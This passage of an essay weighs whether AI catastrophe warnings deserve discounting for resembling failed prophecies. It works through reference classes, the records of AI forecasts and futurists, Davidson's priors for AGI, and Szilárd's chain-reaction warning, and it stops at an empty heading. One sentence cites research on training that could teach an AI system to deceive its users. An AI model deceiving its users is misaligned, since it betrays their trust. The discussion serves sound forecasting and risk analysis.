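Miller admitted his error but went on expecting Christ's return until he died in 1849. Many of his followers left. Others kept the date but reinterpreted the event, deciding that on October 22 Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, a claim nobody could check. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this group. In 1856 its prophet Ellen White reported that an angel had said some of the people at a conference would still be alive when Christ returned. She gave no year, so a list of predicted dates could easily miss this prediction, but it still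 had a deadline, which passed when the last person from that conference died.

The main reason to distrust Miller's prediction is the evidence he used, not the enormous change he expected. He relied on a verse that would have read the same whether the world was going to end in 1844 or in 10,000 years. Some of his followers then changed what the prediction meant, so that no observation could count against it.

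### How closely claims about AI resemble prophecies

One reply to the 2010 argument suggested that reference classes work because cases with similar visible features often also share hidden features that determine what happens. Tram projects, for example, share the kinds of problems that delay them as well as rails. A resemblance between AI claims and prophecies is therefore useful only if the shared features are related to whether a claim is true.

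The table compares Miller's prediction with warnings about climate change and AI. Individual warnings vary, so the last two columns describe typical ones.

| Feature | Miller's prediction | Climate warnings | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A verse in the Bible | Physics and measurements | Arguments about machines and evidence from existing systems |
| Cause of the change | An act of God | Greenhouse gases | Machines more capable than people |
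| Openness to evidence | Some followers reinterpreted the failure | Anyone can compare projections with temperatures | Forecasts of progress are testable, but the final catastrophe is harder to test in advance |
| Fixed date | Yes | Usually a gradual process | Usually a range of years |
| Promise of salvation | Yes, for believers | In some activist versions | In many versions, if people control AI |

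AI claims most clearly share with religious prophecies the expectation that the change is near, the enormous stakes and, in many versions, the promise of salvation. The two differ most in their source and in the kind of cause they propose.

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) compares statements by AI executives and commentators with those of the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. It finds similar warnings, promises and appeals to the speaker's foresight. It also notes that the biblical prophets spoke for a god, whereas the AI figures cite no divine source and draw on knowledge gained through study and practice. This difference matters when judging whether their claims are true, because facts about AI systems may change as the systems become more dangerous, while the Bible verse Miller relied on could not change.

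Some of the other parallels that Lagerkvist and colleagues draw are little help in judging whether a claim is true. They count the historian Yuval Noah Harari's denial that he is a prophet as another resemblance, because the prophet Amos denied it too. If accepting the title and refusing it both count, almost anyone who talks about the future could qualify. They also connect OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" with the Hebrew words for "seer". They grant that the phrase may sound commonplace, but argue that it carries more weight from someone the public treats as an authority. Their main argument is that prophetic language gives the AI industry power, which could be true whether or not the industry's predictions are correct.

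A prediction isn't credible just because it involves a natural cause. In 1995 Nancy Lieder began warning that a large planetary object, later known as Nibiru, would have a disastrous encounter with the Earth. Her prediction needed no miracle, since planets can collide, but she said she had learned of it from aliens through an implant in her brain.

AI warnings have stronger support than religious prophecies because the technology exists. One reader answered Briggs by extending his parable. In the reader's version, the man shows that praying to the approaching god works, anyone can learn the rituals, companies have made billions from prayer, and prayers become more effective every year, so it would be reckless to ignore him. This is a good answer to someone who thinks powerful AI is imaginary, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because prayers that worked would not show that the god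 was about to arrive in person or that he would be angry.

#### Dates and testability

People who warn about AI rarely name a day. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, names a year, but Palladium quotes a clarification that 2027 was only its authors' most likely year and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. Palladium also notes that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving specific dates. However, Lagerkvist and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which he said, when pressed by a journalist, that the remaining time looked more like five years than 50.

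A range of years is more honest than a date from numerology, but it is also harder to refute. Palladium complains that careful writers describe possible scenarios and so can never be publicly proven wrong. That is fair when a writer gives no probabilities. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 is testable, though one missed date would be only modest evidence against the forecaster. If someone had predicted October 22 with Miller's level of certainty, the miss would have been strong evidence against them.

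In the essay *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student of philosophy and religion argues that because predictions of the end have such a bad record, a group making a new one should show how its prediction differs from the failures and why the difference makes it more credible. The student argues that climate scientists pass this test, citing an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and ten also roughly matched its rate. AI researchers fail the test, in the student's view, because they have repeatedly promised too much. The student's examples include the disappointments listed in the 1973 Lighthill report on British AI research and a Japanese project that spent $850 million before ending in 1992.

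On this basis the essay rejects Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century and a 0.1% chance from climate change. But it compares two different kinds of prediction. The climate models forecast temperatures, not human extinction, so their success doesn't show that Ord's 0.1% is too low. The comparable AI forecasts, about what machines will be able to do, have predicted progress both too early and too late. One commenter pointed to recent progress that came faster than forecasters expected, and the essay's author accepted that this made AI risk somewhat more credible.

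Another commenter asked how the test would have treated the person who first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured the warming. He had no record of successful climate predictions, so a strict version of the test would have classed him with the prophets. A new science starts without a track record, and its first warnings may leave the most time to act.

#### The promise of salvation

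Among claims about AI, the optimistic ones most closely resemble religious prophecy in content. The article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares early Jewish and Christian visions of the end with popular books on robotics. Early believers expected God to resurrect them in glorified bodies, while the robotics writers expected evolution to guarantee that people would move their minds into machines and live in perfect virtual bodies. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on Geraci's account of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who imagined a paradise brought about by robots and AI.

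People who warn of extinction offer no such guarantee, but many of them combine the two outcomes. Palladium describes Yudkowsky's view as extermination by default, or a permanent utopia if people solve alignment in time, which is close to the choice in Briggs's parable.

This story also fits secular dangers. The Social Science Research Council essay divides apocalyptic stories into stages in which a crisis builds, something intervenes and a better world follows. Its secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Since an asteroid really could be heading for Earth, a danger can fit the story and still be real.

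### Resemblance as evidence

The resemblance still tells us something if false claims take a prophetic form more often than true ones. How much it tells us depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% before noticing the resemblance, and that 60% of false claims about such catastrophes sound like prophecies. The result then depends on how many true ones do (all these figures are invented):

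| True claims that sound like prophecies | Likelihood ratio | Probability after noticing the resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 6% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.11% |

Briggs's argument seems to require the resemblance alone to take this person from 10% to almost zero. For that to happen, true claims would have to sound like prophecies about a hundred times less often than false ones, which is hard to believe. If AI could kill everyone, anyone giving an accurate warning would have to say that the stakes were enormous and, if people could prevent the disaster, that their conduct mattered. Features that follow from a claim's content appear whether the claim is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

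Other features, such as promising paradise or casting the people who give the warning as saviours, are more suspicious because a true warning doesn't need them. People may also enjoy such stories for reasons unconnected with the evidence. According to a Religion News Service commentary, some believers find speculation about the end reassuring because it confirms God's power and puts them on his side, and something similar happens when AI enthusiasts predict doom. If appealing stories spread more easily, false claims that survive will tend to have these features. This could justify a ratio of a half or perhaps a tenth, but nobody has measured it.

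The weight the resemblance deserves also depends on what else a person knows. One of Briggs's critics imagined the world's most optimistic man saying on a sunny day that the weather is lovely. His optimism is a reason to doubt his word, but it hardly matters to someone who can see the sky. Similarly, the record of past prophets matters less to people who have checked the argument for AI risk themselves than to people who believe it because others do.

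Few people can check the argument for AI risk as easily as they can check the weather. Another commenter pointed out that people have often heard convincing arguments for false conclusions, and so learn not to trust an argument just because they can't find the flaw. The commenter also thought that the people working on AI risk reason better than most believers in prophecy. That may be true, but many of those believers would have said the same about themselves, and people's belief that they reason carefully doesn't show that their predictions have been accurate.

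### Why the resemblance justifies only one update

An online reply to a popular talk criticizing the idea of AI risk accepted that the idea belongs to several suspect classes, including promises of immortality and predictions of an approaching apocalypse. But it argued that this is a single piece of evidence, which justifies lowering the idea's probability once, not each time someone repeats the comparison.

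A likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers a probability of 10% to 5.3%. Someone who repeats this update for each article comparing AI researchers to a doomsday cult will be at 0.35% after five articles, even though they have learned only that five writers noticed the same resemblance.

A long list of parallels can cause the same mistake within one article. People who predict a god-like machine often also predict paradise or ruin, so the second parallel adds little to the first. Briggs also mentions that many effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good, in which concern about AI is common) pledge part of their income, eat special diets and gather to discuss shared texts. He finds this interesting about the community, but these practices are even weaker evidence about what AI will do, and other commenters noted that secular movements hold gatherings too.

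Sceptics can also double-count an AI claim's resemblance to religious prophecy, even if they have heard the comparison only once. Someone who starts from the 1 in 202 figure for failed prophecies has already treated the claim as another prophecy, so lowering that figure because the claim sounds religious would use the same fact again.

The rule applies to believers as well. The online reply told them to actually lower their estimate and say so, not just acknowledge the comparison and keep the old number. It then offered evidence for taking AI risk seriously, mainly that many visibly accomplished people do, which was not true of the prediction that the world would end in 2012. Each new signature shouldn't count as separate evidence either if the signatories have persuaded one another.

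New evidence does justify a further update. If people who warned about AI set a firm date and it passed without incident, that failure would be more informative than another failed prophecy from the 19th century, because it would concern AI itself.

### The conquest of Mexico

Some of Briggs's critics accepted his method but proposed a different reference class. One asked readers to imagine the Aztec court in 1519. A scout reports that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats, and a few priests suggest that a god has returned. A ruler who knew how often the priests had been wrong might dismiss the report, but two years later the Spaniards and their allies had taken the Aztec capital. The critic added that many other societies had suddenly faced invaders with better technology, perhaps more often than prophets had predicted the end.

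The example needs some correction. Many historians doubt that the Aztecs took Hernán Cortés for a god, since the story comes from accounts written after the conquest. The few hundred Spaniards also did not win by technology alone. They had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed much of the population. The example was also chosen in hindsight, and nobody has counted the times scouts raised an alarm about strangers who then sailed away.

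Briggs answered that he had defined his class by the form of the claim, which is that a god-like creature is coming and our preparations decide whether we get heaven or ruin. This class is narrower than all sudden changes and gives sceptics a principled reason to leave out most invasions. Another commenter replied that the arrival of conquerors with overwhelming force fits even this narrower class surprisingly well. The heavenly half is harder to match, and the nearest case the commenter could find was the American naval expedition under Matthew Perry, which forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s.

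Briggs and his critics were partly estimating different probabilities. Failed prophecies are evidence about whether a predicted arrival will happen, while conquests are evidence about what follows once a much more powerful group has arrived. Someone might use the prophecies to estimate a 5% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century, and the conquests to estimate a 50% chance that its arrival would go badly. Their estimate of disaster would then be 2.5%. Neither set of cases would give them a reason to change the estimate they based on the other.

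Defining the class by form has another problem. One commenter rewrote the parable for environmentalists. In that version, human greed will bring disaster, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and a harmonious life awaits everyone if people change their ways. If form alone decides membership, this warning belongs with Miller's too. But *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* treats climate science as its model of a trustworthy warning. To keep climate change out of the class, a sceptic has to consider the evidence behind the claim, and people who warn about AI can then ask the sceptic to consider their evidence too.

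## Forecasts that a technology would transform society

Forecasts about technology resemble claims about AI more closely than religious prophecies do, and earlier forecasts about AI resemble them most closely. Researchers began predicting machines as capable as people in the 1950s, so a sceptic can check how those predictions turned out.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey. He also marked each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

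The experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. About a third of them (21 of 62) expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI had similar horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference. They had expected this, because experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received that feedback. They also tested the joke that researchers always predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. It seems to be wrong, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

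Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it that comes due must fail, however good the forecasters are. Forecasts of powered flight that came due before 1903 all failed for the same reason. The 15 failures therefore show that AI did not arrive early, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will arrive in the next decade. This makes it misleading to treat them as a success rate of zero, from which the rule of succession would give the next forecast a 1 in 17 chance.

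The similar horizons are a stronger reason to doubt the forecasts. If forecasters say "about 20 years" in 1965 and again in 2010, their forecasts aren't responding to how close the technology is, so a new forecast of 20 years is almost no evidence that it is close (the likelihood ratio is near 1). However, two thirds of the experts chose some other horizon, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the clustering weak evidence.

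The database also over-represents people who wanted to make their forecasts public. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same data, found that people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

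### How much the early AI researchers promised

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some predictions from that period were indeed optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

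Other famous failures look less clear-cut in context. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained enough errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial believable. The quotation may therefore not belong in a count of failed forecasts.

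A 1972 survey suggests the pioneers weren't typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Armstrong's procedure counts a survey like this as one data point, with the same weight as a single person's guess.

Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. If he is right, the boom is evidence that investors overpay for new technology, but it hardly counts as another failed prediction of human-level AI, though people often cite it as one. The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power instead of citing the success of expert systems. In 1984, near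 the height of the boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn against inflated expectations, which is where the term "AI winter" comes from.

A reader in the 1960s could also have learned from the arguments themselves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI research in 1965, which Muehlhauser finds largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most AI researchers ignored it. Muehlhauser isn't sure the critique would have persuaded him at the time, since the field's experts thought it was poor.

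Some of the early forecasts eventually came true. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No machine could reliably do that in 2000, but Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took one model for the human in 73% of such conversations. Simon and Turing were both wrong about the date, but graders may disagree about whether they were also wrong about the technology.

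### How grading rules change a futurist's record

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future, so he commissioned a study from the firm Arb Research. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and marked each as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses.

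The table gives the results Karnofsky reported in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left out ambiguous cases and near misses when calculating the success rate. The last column counts them all as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Harsher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
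| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov and found Clarke respectable. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions Arb rated as difficult, of which he got one right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but far from hopeless, and that even a record like theirs would justify taking forecasts about AI seriously.

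The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in the same year. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Many of the others had been too vague to grade.

The gap comes partly from the people studied and partly from the grading rules. Luu counts a near miss as a miss and refuses to grade a statement that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make it false. Arb marked some such statements as right. It also counted as correct some predictions that an existing trend would continue, such as Asimov's prediction that pollution would become harder to bear. Luu thinks the three writers would still beat the futurists under stricter rules, but by a smaller margin.

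Kurzweil's record shows how much the rules can matter for one person:

| Predictions | Grading rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 predictions, as assessed by his business partner | Being off by a year or two counts as right | 86% |
| Predictions for 2009 | "Weakly true" counts as right, undecided cases left out | About 50% |
| Predictions for 2019 | Share of all volunteers' votes that were "true" | 12% |
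| Predictions for 2019 | Average vote on each prediction must round to "true" | 3% |
| A Wikipedia list cited for the 86% claim | Luu's strict reading | 7% |

The rows cover different sets of predictions, but the third and fourth use the same votes. Volunteers could skip predictions, so adding up the votes gives more weight to the predictions that more people rated. Luu objects that the 12% therefore doesn't measure how many predictions came true. The criticism is fair, although the 3% is a harsh measure because it counts only predictions with near-unanimous approval.

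Graders can disagree even when they use the same rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using Arb's three grades. The model and Arb's human graders gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had scored. One article is a tiny sample, but if three grades in ten depend on the grader, a difference of ten percentage points between two futurists is weak evidence that one was more accurate.

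In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because so many are too imprecise to judge. Few forecasters stated their confidence, which matters because a forecaster who is right 45% of the time has done well if he claimed 45% confidence but badly if he claimed 95%. Karnofsky gives the example of *The Year 2000* by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, a famous work of professional futurism from the 1960s. About 45% of its forecasts were accurate, and Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener had implied a confidence of 90% or more.

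None of these percentages is a base rate for epochal claims. Most of the graded predictions concern single products and trends, and being right about phone screens is poor evidence for being right about the end of work. Luu notes that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones, for instance that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, while his forecast that life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year by 2011 failed. The futurists on the list generally described a world remade by many enormous changes, of which few arrived. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who predicted moderate changes in a field he knew well, got about half right. (Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so his score can't be compared directly with those from Wikipedia's list.)

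Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the science fiction writers' because people have spent thousands of hours on them and state explicit probabilities. Luu replies that adding probabilities to a guess doesn't improve it. In one prominent model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computation becomes. Luu thinks the model's assumption about the fall in price is arbitrary.

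### How often a technology transforms society

Counting technologies instead of forecasts gives an event rate. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it improves over a long time, spreads through most of the economy and makes many other inventions possible. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Ten arrived before 1700, including writing, iron and printing. Six more came in the late 18th and 19th centuries, including the steam engine, railways and electricity. Seven came in the 20th century, including the computer and the internet. The only entry for the 21st century is nanotechnology, which was still partly a forecast in 2005.

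The list gives very different rates for different periods. Twenty-four technologies in about 11,000 years is one every 460 years, which implies a 2% chance of a new one in a given decade. At the 20th-century rate, the chance is about 50%. Someone who thinks innovation has permanently sped up will prefer the second figure.

Counting per invention requires a denominator, and the choice of denominator changes the result even more. The United States has issued more than 12 million patents since its current numbering began in 1836, and about 12 of the technologies on the list date from then or later. In the table below, the other two denominators and the eight hyped successes are made-up numbers, because nobody has a complete list of either group.

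| Denominator | Inventions | General-purpose technologies among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patented inventions | 12,000,000 | 12 | 1 in 1 million |
| Major inventions | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Inventions announced at the time as world-changing | 50 | 8 | 16% |

The first row includes improved bottle openers, so it is the wrong class for anything already used by hundreds of millions of people. The second row has the opposite problem, because historians tend to call an invention major after seeing its effects. The third row is closest to the position of someone hearing a claim about AI, but it is the hardest to fill in, because people forget the excitement about technologies that, unlike electricity, came to nothing. If the real number of hyped inventions were 400 instead of 50, the rate would fall from 16% to 2%.

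A general-purpose technology may also fall well short of transforming the human world. The list includes lean production, a way of running factories with little waste and small stocks. If only farming and the Industrial Revolution count as transformations, at most four of the 24 entries qualify (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory system). AI may not be a new case either, since one could treat it as the latest use of the computer.

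#### Sudden jumps

Some claims about AI depend on its arriving suddenly. In a study completed in 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in about three dozen technological trends. It found ten clear cases in which one event advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Another 53 jumps were smaller or less clear. The researchers mostly examined trends in which someone already suspected a jump, so the share of these trends with a jump would overstate how common jumps are in general.

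The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's article on the history of technology and judged that 19 had involved a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a rate of 24%. This is a rate for major inventions, because Wikipedia's editors choose technologies that people still care about, and it depends on one person's judgments.

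Neither study measures whether a technology transformed society. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, is one of AI Impacts' ten big jumps because it was much larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money and had little effect on society. The steam engine, by contrast, changed a great deal through more than a century of gradual improvement. The 24% is therefore useful for judging whether AI will advance abruptly, but it doesn't estimate the chance that AI will transform the world.

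### Davidson's prior for human-level AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this kind of evidence to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by year. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method uses only the date when people started trying to build AGI, their lack of success so far, and the record of comparable efforts. It deliberately ignores how close current systems seem to be to AGI.

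Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson's model treats AI development as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. The rule of succession also works with such trials, but Davidson thinks it has severe problems here. If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, is one trial, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1957. A forecast made in 1956 using the rule would also give AGI about a 98% chance of arriving by 2020.

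Davidson therefore lets the user choose the probability of success on the first trial. With the simplest version of his rule, if that probability is f, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (1/f + n).

Setting f to 1/2 gives the rule of succession. Another input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the probability. It equals 1 in the formula above, and a smaller number makes each failure lower the probability further.

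Davidson used several reference classes to settle on a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300 for a trial of one year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Another is famous mathematical conjectures, which have a known goal but no known route to it. AI Impacts had found that about half of the well-remembered conjectures stay open for more than 117 years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of resolution of about 1 in 170. A third is technologies that transformed work and society. If farming and industry are the only two cases in 10,000 years, the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000, but it is much higher if one measures time by the amount of innovation, since most innovation is recent.

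The following table applies the formula with 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2020, as seen from 1956 | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2021–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (rule of succession) | 98% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 18% | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 7.0% |

Six decades of failure have little effect on the estimates in the lower rows. A starting yearly chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364, because anyone who began with such a low probability already expected a long wait. The failures since 1956 are therefore strong evidence against AGI only for someone who began with a fairly high probability.

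The low starting probability also makes the start date matter less than it did in the dispute between MacAskill and Ord. Counting from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer, lowers the probability from 4.2% to 3.3%. Under the rule of succession, the same change lowers it from 20% to 8%.

#### Counting researchers and computation

The table counts each calendar year as one attempt, which is odd because a handful of people worked on AI in 1957 and many thousands did in 2020. Davidson also ran versions of the model in which an attempt is a 1% increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computation used to develop AI systems.

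As a simplified example, suppose the computation used for the largest AI system grew by 50% a year for the past 60 years and will quadruple every year for the next ten. If each 1% increase in computation counts as a trial, each past year contains about 41 trials and each of the next ten about 139. The next decade then contains 1,393 trials, compared with 2,445 in the previous 60 years. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300 a year, counting each calendar year as a trial gives a 2.7% chance of AGI in that decade. Counting each 1% increase as a trial instead, and dividing the same yearly probability by the old rate of 41 increases a year, gives an 8.7% chance.

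Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts computation. Combining these and some other variations, he arrives at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. For 2100, he gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in a review of AI forecasts for Epoch AI, rated this the best of the models based on an outside view. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Nobody could have observed such a trial, but anyone who thinks that AGI was very unlikely to arrive in 1957, and not quite impossible, has already accepted a rough value for its probability and can use the formula to work out what follows.

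A more serious limitation is that the model counts each year only as a success or a failure. A year in which AI systems learn to write working programs but fall short of AGI counts the same as a year in which nothing happens, and both lower the probability. Adding the five years from 2021 to 2025 to the calendar version lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. Davidson excluded progress on purpose, so the result is a prior, and anyone using it today has to update it on what AI systems have learned to do since. In his next large model, in 2023, he instead forecast AI from growth in computation and the automation of AI research.

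### Do early failures still count once the inputs have grown?

People who expect AGI soon often say that the forecasts of the 1960s failed because computers were far too weak. On this view, the early decades hardly count as attempts, so their failures are little evidence about attempts with more powerful computers. The computation-based version of Davidson's model partly reflects this argument by giving recent years more weight.

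Inputs also grew during earlier AI booms, which is a reason for caution. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. An investor could have said in 1988 that past disappointments no longer applied because spending had grown several hundredfold, but an AI winter followed. If every generation can dismiss earlier failures because its own computers are better, no record of failure will ever count as evidence.

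The disagreement depends on what earlier AI efforts lacked. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", problems that yield to more work and money, from "insight", problems that need a new idea. Growing inputs make an old failure less relevant only if the obstacle was grind. They found that many forecasters expected AI once computers matched the brain's processing power, without arguing that no new ideas would be necessary. Funding in the 1980s mostly paid for more hand-written rules, which didn't produce general intelligence.

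Since then the evidence has moved towards grind, though new ideas also played a part. Language models became much more capable as companies trained them with more computation and data. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that the speed of this improvement in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI milestones with experts' forecasts. AI wrote simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. But experts had also expected machines to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and machines had done neither when the comparison was published.

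Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the journalist Dylan Matthews. He knew several people who built their careers on the belief that AI would be enormously important. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits that he thought this was a poor choice and that it turned out better than he could have imagined. His acquaintances are a small and memorable sample, and their success supports the claim that AI would matter a great deal, which is weaker than the claim that it will transform or end the human world.

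The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected are also beginning to reach their target dates. A 2011 forecast that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away implies a date between 2027 and 2036, and Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. AI systems now write software and hold conversations that many people can't distinguish from a human's, so part of the dispute is now over what should count as human-level. Graders would need to settle that before the dates arrive to score these forecasts fairly.

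## Expert warnings about new weapons and other hazards

Many of the people who warn about AI build it or study it. They may accept that prophets and futurists have poor records, but ask to be compared with other specialists, such as the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb. Unlike prophets and futurists, specialists in this class name a physical mechanism before it has done any harm. Other experts can repeat the calculation or run a small experiment, which nobody could do with the verse from the Book of Daniel that William Miller relied on.

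Warnings about AI fit this class to varying degrees. A researcher who describes how a certain kind of training could teach a system to deceive its users has named a mechanism that others can test. Someone who argues only that more intelligent beings tend to displace less intelligent ones has given others much less to test.

### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, relates that the next day Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a way to do it. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, and the number of reactions would double at every step. About 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

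Szilárd had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic weapons a year earlier, and he immediately saw that a chain reaction could have a military use. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, though he did not yet know which element would work. It turned out to be uranium, which the German chemist Otto Hahn found in December 1938 could be split by neutrons. Within about a week of the news getting out, Enrico Fermi and two other physicists had each independently thought of the chain reaction.

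MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a case study of Szilárd by the researcher Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. It credits him with correctly foreseeing that a nuclear chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one could have thousands of times the force of any earlier bomb, and that such a weapon might be critical in the war with Germany. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The particular disaster Szilárd feared, a German bomb, never came, and Germany's bomb project turned out to be far behind the American one. The American bombs instead killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

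It is also unclear how much his warning achieved. Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. MIRI found that the committee Roosevelt created in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. Ord describes a badly run American programme that made little progress until a physicist from the British project flew over to ask why the Americans had ignored the British results.

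Before anyone had tested whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord sees the same misunderstanding about the word "conservative" in discussions of AI. People who build AI systems call it conservative to assume that progress won't be faster than expected, and safety researchers call it conservative to assume that it will be. Reassurance like Fermi's is weak evidence of safety if it comes from a professional habit of understatement.

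### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

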